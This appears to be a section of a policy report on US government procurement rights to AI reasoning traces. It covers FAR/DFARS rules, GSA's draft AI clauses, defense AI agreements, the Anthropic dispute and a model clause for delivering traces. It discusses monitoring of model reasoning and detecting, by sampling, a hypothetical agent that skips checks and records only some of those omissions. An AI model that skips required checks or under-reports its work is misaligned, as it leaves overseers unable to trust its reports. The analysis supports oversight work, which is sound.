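A buyer can't easily avoid the commercial rules by declaring the model noncommercial. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, an earlier DoD purchase of the same item under commercial procedures counts as a determination that the item is commercial. Only the head of the contracting activity can override that determination, and must explain why in writing. Contracting officers may also treat products and services from nontraditional defense contractors as commercial.

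Companies defend the distinction between commercial and noncommercial software. In an earlier DFARS rulemaking, several respondents objected to DoD's plan to apply a statute on software acquisition to commercial software, arguing that Congress had meant it to cover only noncommercial software.

### Current numbering of the software rules

Anyone who cites FAR 12.212 or DFARS 227.7202 in a December 2026 contract has to be careful with the section numbers, because an executive order of April 2025 started a rewrite of the whole FAR. The FAR Council, the interagency body in charge of the FAR, explains in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) that it first issued model *class deviations*, which replace parts of the codified regulation until formal rulemaking. DoD contracting officers have used the revised texts instead of the codified ones since 1 February 2026.

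| Version | Status | Where the commercial-software rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Codified regulations | DoD contracting officers use the deviations instead | FAR 12.212 and DFARS 227.7202 |
| Class deviations | In use at DoD since 1 February 2026 | Probably FAR 12.107; DFARS 212.107-70, which refers to 227.7202 |
| Proposed FAR rules | Parts 12 and 27 proposed on 18 September 2026 | May change again in the final rule |

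The number 12.107 is inferred from the DFARS, whose sections take their numbers from the FAR sections they supplement. DoD's new Part 212 covers technical data at 212.106 and software at 212.107-70, so the old FAR 12.211 and 12.212 appear to have become 12.106 and 12.107.

DoD's two deviations do not match. The new Part 212 refers readers to 227.7102 for technical data about commercial products and to 227.7202 for commercial software. But in the new Part 227, 227.7102 is empty (marked "Reserved"), and all of subpart 227.71 concerns noncommercial products and software. DoD has presumably gathered the commercial rules in subpart 227.72, where 227.7202 may no longer cover exactly what it used to. Some copies of the rules are also outdated; in February 2026, CustomsMobile's *Subpart 227.72—Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights* still listed the codified sections.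 A contract should therefore identify the rule by its title and date as well as its number.

The wording could change again. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) that the proposed rules go further than the deviations and that the last set of proposals was still to come. The FAR Council also plans to revise the FAR's definitions of commercial computer software, computer software and technical data. The DFARS will go through its own rulemaking, according to Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*. A vendor or department that relies on one of these definitions may have to argue its case again under the final rules.

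### The March 2026 draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the government can use. Unlike the software rules, its draft AI clause addresses reasoning directly. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026 and another in March. The March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), is headed "FEB 2026", so citations of it give different dates.

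GSA defines Data Outputs to include "content generated by the AI System in the performance of this contract". Its examples include responses, analyses, metadata, logs and "any other output or action produced by the AI System". Data Inputs and Data Outputs make up Government Data, which the government owns. Any intellectual property rights the contractor obtains in this data pass to the government immediately. The vendor keeps the AI system and its base models.

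A separate paragraph on human oversight covers "intermediary processing such as reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes". The system must summarize the steps from input to output and make the summary available to the government. At a minimum, the government gets a summary of actions and decision points, the reasons for any choice between models, and the retrieval methods with links and excerpts from the sources. For the ship question, the analyst would see excerpts from the ownership records, but only a summary of how the model chose between two conflicting databases.

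The draft doesn't state whether raw traces are themselves Government Data. The argument that they are, and that the contractor must make them exportable, goes like this:

1. The model generates the trace while performing the contract.
2. Data Outputs include generated content, whether or not the vendor displays it.
3. GSA excludes only technical data that contain no government data or usage context, such as token counts. The ship trace contains both.
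4. The contractor must provide tools to export all Government Data in an open, machine-readable format.
5. Therefore, the contractor must provide tools to export the raw trace.

The exclusion supports this reading, because GSA evidently considered the by-products of a model's work and excluded token counts but not the tokens themselves. Providing an encrypted trace would not be enough, since the draft also rules out proprietary formats that make the government dependent on a vendor. The vendor also could not rely on its standard terms, because the clause overrides them. Under the draft license, the system must not refuse to produce data outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and a policy of hiding raw traces appears to be one.

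The opposing argument relies on the oversight paragraph, where GSA places reasoning between the input and the output, so it would be odd to call reasoning an output. A duty to summarize the reasoning would also seem to add little if the government already owned every raw trace and could export it. Lawyers often let a specific provision prevail over a general definition, and the oversight paragraph is the more specific of the two. On this view, only the summary becomes Government Data, and a vendor that supplies an adequate summary has met its obligations.

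The redundancy argument is fairly weak because a clause could sensibly provide for both a short on-screen summary for operators and the full text for evaluators. The oversight paragraph also sets a minimum and does not limit the government's other rights. GSA's silence on raw traces is a stronger argument. The leading vendors were withholding them when GSA wrote the draft, and it could easily have added a sentence if it had wanted to end that practice.

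The wording alone favors the government, but not by enough to rely on. US courts tend to read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, which here is the government, unless the ambiguity was so obvious that the contractor should have asked about it before signing. The draft let the parties to an individual order change the paragraphs on ownership and export by agreement, so they could have settled the question in the order.

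Even on the government's reading, the vendor can export only traces that still exist, and the draft imposes no general duty to keep them. The closest provisions require tools that let the government record processing activities, and require logs to be preserved for at least 90 days after a security incident involving Government Data. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete all Government Data unless the government instructs otherwise in writing. An investigator who asks for the ship trace six months after the boarding could find that it no longer exists, even though the government owned it.

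If raw traces are Government Data, the vendor also may not train models on them. Its staff may review them only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the vendor must record each access in a log the government can see. These limits would benefit a department even if it never received a trace, but they would also restrict the vendor's own monitoring of traces.

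### Changes in the June revision

GSA published a revision of its 6 March draft clause on 17 June 2026, at 91 FR 36559 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new clause applies only when a large language model (LLM) will process Government Data, with exceptions for models that are embedded in common commercial products or incidental to the purchase. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, quotes much of the new clause's text in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

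| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data Outputs | Content generated by the AI system under the contract | Content generated by the LLM under the contract, even if it derives from the contractor's Background Data |
| Ownership of Data Outputs | Government | Government |
| Intermediate steps | The system must summarize them | Some duty to disclose them remains, apparently among the documentation duties |
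| Trade secrets | No express exception | Exception to the documentation duties |
| Refusals based on the vendor's policies | Not allowed | Provision removed |
| Export | All Government Data, in formats such as JSON or XML | Government Data, in open or standard machine-readable formats |

*Background Data* is proprietary content that the contractor already had and that the model may draw on, for example by searching the contractor's documents. A vendor can't easily call the ship trace Background Data, because the trace did not exist before the analyst asked her question. The vendor might say that the trace derives from Background Data, but in the June draft GSA now claims an output "regardless of whether such output incorporates or is derived from Background Data", which strengthens the case that a raw trace belongs to the government.

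The duty to summarize reasoning seems to have become weaker. GSA has not dropped the subject, since the Coalition complains about "the level of intermediate-step disclosure the proposed clause requires" and cites a "Transparency and Auditability" provision at paragraph (f)(7)(vi). Paragraph (f)(7) covers "existing commercial documentation or disclosures" that the contractor must provide when the government asks. If the summary requirement is now in that paragraph, the system no longer has to summarize its reasoning for every answer, and the contractor only has to supply material on request. The vendor could offer its ordinary summaries, or perhaps just a general description of how the product reasons. A buyer who wants to rely on this duty should check the exact wording of (f)(7)(vi) in the Federal Register.

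Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the trade-secret exception as one "from documentation obligations", so the classification of traces matters more than it did in March. If a department requests raw traces as documentation, the vendor can invoke the exception and has a good argument, since it keeps the text secret and rivals try hard to get it. If the traces are Data Outputs, the department can request them under the export paragraph, and an exception from documentation obligations would not help the vendor.

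But the department would have lost another useful argument, because GSA removed the provision against refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. Without that provision, a vendor can more easily defend a policy of hiding raw traces.

The June draft also affects where a vendor could store traces. It lists controls to keep contractors' staff from viewing Government Data, including audit logs that do not capture the data itself. If raw traces are Government Data, the vendor would have to store them outside those logs.

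Another June provision would help even a buyer who receives only summaries. The contractor must give 30 days' notice of planned material changes that affect the service, including a new or materially changed LLM. Summarizers are language models too, so a vendor replacing its summarizer would arguably have to give the government this notice.

### Industry objections and status

The Coalition's main objection is that most contractors use or build products on models that others develop and run, and can't make the developer reveal the model's reasoning steps. The June draft lets a contractor show due diligence by passing the requirements on to the developer or by obtaining a signed attestation from it. The Coalition replies that the major developers don't accept such terms or sign such attestations for individual contracts. It wants GSA to limit the transparency duties to information the contractor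 has or controls, and to protect contractors when a developer refuses to cooperate.

This objection is strong for an integrator, who can't deliver a trace that the API never returned, but much weaker for a developer that sells directly to the government. The Coalition also proposes that GSA itself negotiate government terms with the leading model companies and publish a list of those it accepts. That makes good sense for raw traces, because normally only the company running the model has them in readable form.

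The Coalition also wants contractors to keep privately funded intellectual property that contains no government data, including "model know-how incorporated into or reflected in Data Outputs". Such know-how is likely to appear in a raw trace. But the trace produced in answering a government question will nearly always contain government data, so this exception might not cover it.

The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license and the protection for contractors' intellectual property (PSC, 2026). It asked GSA to narrow the government's data ownership further and to phase the clause in. It also said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. This problem matters less for raw traces, because an agency that runs an open-weight model itself can save the traces without the developer's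 help.

The June notice did not put the clause into force. The Federal Register lists the notice as a proposed rule, but GSA says in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that it wants feedback "before taking future action (e.g., deviation and/or formal rulemaking)". GSA accepted comments until 3 August 2026. The agency could still adopt the clause through a class deviation, which it did not issue in June, or through formal rulemaking. In December 2026, a contracting officer should treat the clause as a proposal unless GSA has since taken one of those steps.

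### M-26-04 and sensitive technical data

A vendor that wants to refuse a request for raw traces may also cite a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) implements an executive order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy. In it, OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that "compel a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights".

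OMB does not say whether raw traces count as sensitive technical data. Its only example is model weights, which reveal far more than traces because anyone with the weights can run the model. The words "where practicable" allow exceptions for a department with a documented need, and a vendor that agrees to sell traces as a priced option is not being compelled to disclose them. The sentence also concerns information that agencies collect to check compliance with the memo's two principles, and an evaluator asking why the model dismissed the tanker explanation usually has a different purpose.

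The OMB memo also does little to help a department obtain traces. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to send feedback. They may ask for more when the planned use requires it, including product features that show where an output came from. A department could argue that a raw trace qualifies as such a feature, but the memo never mentions reasoning text.

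M-26-04 applies to military departments but not to *national security systems*, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, command and control, and weapons, as well as systems that handle classified information. OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to these systems as far as practicable. The memo's requirements probably wouldn't cover the ship tool, but they would cover a chatbot that answers payroll questions at the same headquarters. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

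### What binds a defense buyer

| Instrument | Binding on a defense buyer? | Effect on raw traces |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial-software rules in the FAR and DFARS | Yes, in ordinary procurement contracts | Vendor may refuse if a trace counts as technical information about its software; the parties may agree otherwise |
| DFARS rules for noncommercial data and software | Yes, when the product is not commercial | Department must specify what it wants delivered |
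| GSA draft, March 2026 | No | Model wording on ownership, export and summaries |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No, unless GSA adopts it and the buyer orders through a GSA contract | Model wording; still unclear whether traces are Government Data |
| M-26-04 | Yes, except for national security systems | Discourages compelled disclosure of sensitive technical data |

Who controls a reasoning trace can depend on how an office buys the model. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intends its clause for governmentwide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule. If GSA adopts the clause, a defense office that orders a model through the Schedule could have it in its contract, while another defense office that contracts directly with the developer would have to negotiate similar terms. The codified DFARS subpart on software, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, does not apply to software bought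 under GSA schedule contracts.

The commercial-software rules are the main constraint on an intelligence office that buys the ship tool directly from a developer under an ordinary contract. Under these rules, the office can ask for raw traces, and the vendor can refuse. If the office uses an other transaction agreement, which is outside most standard procurement regulations, its access depends even more on the terms the two sides sign.

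## What defense AI agreements have secured so far

The Pentagon's best-known purchases of commercial AI models take this negotiated form, so the two sides could have agreed to almost any terms on raw traces. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Published accounts of these agreements describe briefings, exercises and engineers on loan, but no right to raw traces, though the government has redacted much of the text.

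### The legal form of the 2025 awards

The department described the Anthropic award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" in a notice reproduced on HigherGov, a database of federal awards. Anthropic described it the same way and said it would last two years. The notice for OpenAI, also on HigherGov, has the same wording but dates from June 2025, a month before the department announced all four awards together.

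The notices indicate that Anthropic and OpenAI have other transaction agreements. For those two companies, the notices are better evidence than DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, which calls the awards indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, an ordinary procurement form in which an agency places orders as needs arise. Google and xAI probably have other transaction agreements too, because the four sets of documents share a good deal of language. But Google's own announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), describes its award only as a contract.

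The $200 million is a ceiling, and the department committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The ceiling is therefore not evidence that the department paid for anything as unusual as raw traces.

Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) describes a prototype other transaction agreement as a flexible, legally binding instrument for funding research and prototypes, exempt from some of the regulations on traditional contracts. The commercial-software rules and the standard data-rights clauses apply only if the parties write them in. The parties decide whether the vendor supplies raw reasoning traces, how long anyone keeps them, who may read them and what they cost.

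This freedom can also hurt the department. If an office signs an agreement that doesn't mention traces, it has no standard clause to rely on. It would have to ask for an amendment, and under a fixed-amount agreement the vendor would probably want more money.

The department may have less bargaining power if it waits until the production stage to ask for access to a model's reasoning. The statute on prototype agreements allows a follow-on production contract without a new competition if the department competed the original award and the prototype succeeded. HigherGov lists both the Anthropic and OpenAI awards as competed. By the production stage, the department may also have built its tools around one vendor's model.

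The Pentagon has previously bought aircraft without securing the technical data rights it needed to maintain them. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of how the department acquires rights in AI systems, cites a 2006 Government Accountability Office report in which auditors found that the Army and Air Force lacked such rights for several systems, including the C-17 and F-22. In August 2025, after the original AI awards but before the later amendments, the department published a guide to help contracting officers secure the rights they need in AI systems.

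### What the released documents contain

The Intercept's September 2026 article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* is the fullest public source on the four agreements. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

| Term | Agreements | What it offers an evaluator of the ship answer |
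|---|---|---|
| Briefings on model performance | All four | The vendor's general findings, but nothing about this answer |
| Risk forecasting and threat exercises | All four | The vendor's predictions about its own models |
| Tabletop exercises | All four | Practice scenarios with the vendor's engineers and policy staff |
| Embedded engineers | OpenAI, February 2026 amendment | Someone on site to ask, who may or may not be able to read traces |
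| "System Oversight" | OpenAI, February 2026 amendment | Unknown |
| Deliverables added later | Newer versions of the agreements | Unknown |

In a briefing on "frontier AI model performance", the department could ask whether graders saw the model's reasoning traces during training and how monitorability changed from the last version. This would require no new right to data, so an evaluator with an existing agreement could ask now. The vendor might refuse to answer, since the quoted language specifies the subject of the briefings but not the level of detail.

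The Intercept quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Vendors sometimes publish bad news, as OpenAI did about Astra's monitorability. But a vendor chooses what to include in a briefing, and the department has little to check it against. Raw traces would give the department some evidence of its own.

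Under the agreements, the department may also give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. If the department later wants to measure how often a model discloses a planted hint, it should keep the test questions out of the datasets it shares. Otherwise a company might train on them, even by accident, which could make the results unreliable.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 covers its move onto classified networks. Under it, OpenAI engineers help government employees install and use the system, and may work in settings as close to operations as a combatant command. The government fully redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. Judging by its title, the section could cover the department's right to audit the model, OpenAI's right to monitor how the department uses it, or human control of weapons. The released Google and xAI documents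 have no such section.

The redacted text doesn't show whether OpenAI promised the department raw traces. The Google and xAI documents have no oversight section, but that doesn't show whether those companies promised traces either. OpenAI's is the only released agreement for classified deployment, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others, so the comparison may be between OpenAI's classified terms and its competitors' earlier, unclassified ones. The deliverables that the parties added later could also include a right to traces, but the government redacted their descriptions too.

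Two of the readable pages show the department asking OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals, but both parties told The Intercept that these pages were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. A contracting officer planning a new purchase would do better to ask colleagues for the unredacted agreements than to study the public release.

OpenAI's public account of the deal is mostly about permitted uses. The day after the amendment, it published a blog post saying that the agreement prohibits domestic surveillance. In September a spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but neither statement addresses who can read the model's reasoning.

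OpenAI's embedded engineers might be able to see raw reasoning traces. They would have good reason to look at them to find out why a tool keeps failing on a classified network, and they would presumably need a clearance to work there. The Intercept's account doesn't establish whether they have that access. If they do, the department's own evaluators could reasonably ask to view the traces with them, and OpenAI could hardly object that the text is too sensitive to display on that network.

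### Testing models on classified systems

A lawsuit over the department's later ban on Anthropic produced a rare public description of how the military tests a commercial model. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. Before each new model goes into use, the department and outside cloud providers test its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations.

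The court describes these as tests of behavior, which mostly need only the model's answers. Nothing in its description suggests that the evaluators read reasoning traces, though they may have other methods that the order doesn't mention.

Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model once it is deployed. A monitoring safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Since raw traces tend to repeat parts of the prompt, Anthropic presumably can't read Claude Gov's traces either.

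The raw text must exist on those systems at least while the model is generating it, so Anthropic wouldn't have to send the department anything from its own servers. The department would need permission to save the text in readable form, and perhaps a change to the software.

The department does not seem to have access to model weights for now. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the company does not share them, and the other three vendors did not answer the publication's questions about the awards. The court found that Anthropic provides the model to the department or a prime contractor. The official's statement and the court's finding can both be true if the files run on a partner's hardware and the department has no right to open them. In that case, tests that need activations would be impossible on Claude Gov, even with the model physically on an approved network.

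### Defense policy since January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that is mostly about speed. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's study of how the military services buy AI, quotes the strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Three of the strategy's instructions affect access to reasoning.

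Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion in choosing vendors. Courtney reports that approval to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. If the department meets the 30-day deadline, evaluators will have very little time to compare a new model's traces with its predecessor's. They would need the vendor's agreement, the test questions and the reviewers in place before the model arrives.

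The strategy also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not found in statute. If the department adopted a policy that every reasoning model must come with readable traces, a program on a tight schedule could ask the board to waive it. The board could not waive a requirement that Congress had written into law.

The third instruction is a contract term allowing "any lawful use" of the AI that the department buys. The term covers what the department may use a system for. Although Hegseth has described his aim as "full, unrestricted access" to a vendor's models, the term doesn't require the vendor to supply any reasoning or other output that the system normally withholds. An analyst could lawfully use the ship tool to plan a boarding and still receive only a four-sentence summary.

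Congress has focused more on assessment. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a legal blog, predicts that the department will carry out this section in a way that favors speed and fewer constraints on use.

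Courtney's summary of section 1533 doesn't mention a requirement for access to reasoning, but "testing procedures" is broad enough to include it. The framework could state which tests need raw traces and require program offices to obtain them before signing. This would be more useful than a clause in a single agreement because each service now sets its own standard of evidence. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified a maintenance model for aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to use it for ship turbines, it would have to evaluate the model from scratch and would have no obligation to read the Air Force's results. A second service might likewise have to repeat a trace review. The act for fiscal year 2027 may amend section 1533, so anyone relying on the section would need to check.

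Section 1512 requires a security policy that covers, among other threats, model extraction, including hostile distillation. A vendor worried about leaks from a government archive of reasoning traces could cite this requirement to argue against government access.

### Bargaining power in the Anthropic dispute

The dispute between the department and Anthropic is the best public evidence of how hard each side will push over a contract term, though it does not seem to have involved raw traces. In the fall of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

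On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly completed its classified deal on the day of the ban, and Google and xAI soon reached theirs.

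In August the California court struck down the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, which is about sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person" and, in the majority's view, requires no hostile intent.

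Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) treated the request as undecided. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (The National Law Review, 2026) advises defense contractors to treat the surviving designation as in force until a court changes the result. A defense office would need to find out whether it may buy the model before negotiating for access to Claude's reasoning traces.

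The September ruling could make other vendors nervous about refusing any term the department cares about. According to Mondaq, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't access the model afterward, and that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Applying this reasoning to a vendor that only withholds raw traces would be a considerable stretch, because the court was worried about a model that might refuse to work during an operation, and hiding a model's trace doesn't make it work any less well. But a vendor's lawyers would have to consider the possibility, because losing one defense contract can cost a company much more than the contract is worth. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

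The department had its own reasons to want to see the model's reasoning. In its memo justifying the ban, it complained of having to operate a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Raw traces would have helped with biases that the model writes down, but much less with backdoors, which need not show up in the text. The California court found nothing in the record about which less drastic measures the department had considered, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that none was available under the other statute. Neither the court's account of the negotiations nor the commentary on the two rulings mentions an offer or a request to let the department read Claude's traces.

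The department's power also has limits, because a vendor with a model that the government badly wants can survive a refusal, at least for a while. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, his under secretary wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April the White House was discussing uses for Claude Mythos with the company.

Negotiating access to raw traces would be different from negotiating usage restrictions. Hegseth could tell Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns about usage, but he couldn't make that argument about traces, because all four companies hide them in their standard products. If the department left one company, it would face the same policy at the others. Its realistic alternative is an open-weight model, which may be less capable. But the main objection to releasing traces is commercial,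 whereas Anthropic regarded its two usage restrictions as a matter of principle. Negotiators can often settle commercial objections by agreeing on a price and protections against leaks, and Anthropic was once willing to discuss access to full thinking output with ordinary customers.

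## Requiring delivery of raw traces to a government network

The most direct term a department can propose would require the vendor to put a readable copy of every raw trace, or of a defined sample, in storage that the government controls. The commercial-software rules may let a vendor refuse, so the term has to be acceptable to the vendor. The burden on the vendor depends on where the model runs. In a vendor's public cloud, the vendor would have to send out text that it now keeps inside its own systems. On a disconnected classified network, the text is already on machines the government guards, so delivery may require little more than saving it before the software discards it.

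### Where the trace is and who can decrypt it

| Where the model runs | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's commercial cloud | The model generates the trace on the server; the customer gets at most an encrypted copy, which only the vendor's systems can decrypt | The vendor could export readable text without giving anyone a key |
| Government cloud region | Cloud companies run separate regions for secret and top-secret work | Any decryption for classified work happens inside the region |
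| Disconnected classified network | Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts to Claude Gov | Readable text exists on the network while the model writes it, and so does anything needed to decrypt a saved copy |

For the commercial cloud, Anthropic says encrypted blocks from its own API also work on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with account restrictions for four recent models. The systems behind all three platforms must therefore be able to recover the readable text, either with a shared key or through a service that has one. Amazon's and Google's staff may still be unable to read it.

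A government cloud region is a set of data centers that a cloud company reserves for public-sector customers. Oracle runs ten of them, some for secret, top-secret and special access work (Edwards, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 6 as the level for secret data and Level 7 as a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. None of these accounts describes who holds decryption keys or whether anyone saves reasoning text. A region for secret work should have no open connection to a vendor's public servers, so the software that decrypts traces has to run inside the region. The vendor's cleared staff might still administer that software, and a department should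 ask whether they do.

The third setting overlaps with the second, since a classified region is also cut off from the public internet. It includes models that an integrator or the department runs on its own machines. The best public description is the California court's account of Claude Gov, but the department is phasing that product out. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the department's technology chief as saying that the move to other vendors was about 90 percent complete in September. No comparable account exists of how OpenAI's, Google's or xAI's models handle traces on these networks.

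A department should raise trace delivery before a model goes onto a classified network, because connecting the model's server to a trace archive will need security approval like any other connection. Departments now have less time to do this. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries Reuters reporting, says newer AI suppliers have reported getting onto secret and top-secret systems in under three months, down from 18 months or longer.

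### Every trace or a sample

Requiring the vendor to deliver every trace is the easiest contract term to enforce, because any missing trace is a breach. Requiring only a sample exposes less of the vendor's text, but the department has to control which traces are selected. If the vendor picks them, or can tell while the model is running which ones the department will read, the sample is poor evidence about the rest. The department can avoid this by selecting request numbers at random after the answers have arrived, which means the vendor has to keep every trace until then.

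The agent in the earlier example skips the ownership check in 200 of 10,000 cases and writes down 80 of those omissions. If it handles 10,000 cases a day, a 1 percent sample gives the evaluator 100 traces. The chance that none of them mentions a skipped check is about 45 percent on any one day but only 0.4 percent over a week, so a small sample is enough to find a recurring omission.

A 1 percent sample is nearly useless for investigating one incident, since it has only a 1 percent chance of including the trace behind a particular ship boarding. A department that accepts a sample should also get a right of recall, which lets it name any request within a fixed period and receive the trace. This requires someone to store the other 99 percent of traces until that period ends.

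### An illustrative clause

In the following clause, "Covered Request" can mean every request under the contract, or the sampled requests plus any the department recalls. The clause is an illustration, and a contracting officer would need legal advice before using it.

> (a) *Completeness.* For each Covered Request, the Contractor shall deliver to the Government Trace Store all reasoning text exactly as the model generated it, in readable form, including reasoning and progress notes between tool calls and text from requests that stopped early. If the model generated no reasoning text, the Contractor shall deliver a record saying so. The Contractor shall mark the position and token length of any removal and the reason for it. (b) *Versions.* Each record shall identify the request, the exact model version, the reasoning setting, and the version of any summarizer and its prompt, and shall include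 any summary the user received. (c) *Time.* Each record shall give the times, in UTC, at which the model received the request and finished its response. The Contractor shall deliver the record within 24 hours of the response or, for a sampled or recalled request, within 24 hours of the Government's selection. (d) *Retention.* The Contractor shall keep each trace until the Trace Store confirms receipt or the recall period ends. The Government shall keep each record for 12 months, or until any investigation that needs it has ended, and shall then delete it. (e) *Readers.* Only individuals on a list that the Government shares with the Contractor may read records. The Government shall log every access. (f) *Distillation.* The Government and its support contractors shall not use records to train any model that generates text or code. They may train a monitor that produces only scores or labels.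 (g) *Training notice.* Before the Government first uses a model version, the Contractor shall state what share of that version's training episodes exposed reasoning text to a grader, on what kinds of task, at what stage, and how the Contractor checked. The Contractor shall report any correction within seven days of discovering the error. (h) *Resellers.* Before the first Covered Request, the Contractor shall give the Government signed agreements in which the model developer, and every company between it and the Contractor, accept the duties in (a) through (d) and (g).

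Some of the detail in paragraph (a) comes from Anthropic's documentation. Claude may skip reasoning for a simple request and return no thinking block, so without an explicit record nobody could tell an empty trace from a lost one. Customers see at most a summary of each progress note, although they are billed for its full length. Responses that reach a token limit may end partway through the work, and evaluators often want to see these responses.

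The exception in (f) exists because a blanket ban on training would stop the department from building a monitor to screen more traces than its staff can read. A vendor could fairly ask that the monitor stay on the same network as the traces.

The last two paragraphs are modeled on GSA's March draft, which sets a seven-day deadline for reporting changes that noticeably increase bias or weaken safeguards, and makes the contractor responsible for the compliance of any company that supplies the AI system. Paragraph (h) also requires the developer's signature before work starts, because a reseller can't deliver a trace that only the developer has.

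### Acceptance tests

| Paragraph | Test | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Completeness | Send 200 requests, including trivial questions, long searches and some with token limits low enough to cut off the response; compare token counts with the bill | 200 records, with every difference in the counts explained |
| (b) Versions | Run the same requests on two model versions, then have the vendor change the summarizer | Every record names the versions in use |
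| (c) Time | Compare the records with the department's own request log | Times agree within two seconds; records arrive within 24 hours |
| (d) Retention | Interrupt the connection to the store during delivery; later, look for 20 records in their eleventh month and 20 past their deletion date | The interrupted records arrive; the first 20 open and the other 20 are gone |
| (e) Readers | Try to open a record from an account that is not on the list | The attempt fails and appears in the access log |
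| (f) Distillation | Try to copy 1,000 dummy records from the store to a machine used for training models | The transfer fails and the log records it |
| (g) Training notice | Ask the vendor to repeat its check on a fresh sample of episodes while an evaluator watches | The result is consistent with the notice |
| (h) Resellers | Read the signed agreements, then send a request through the reseller | A complete record arrives with the developer's version label |

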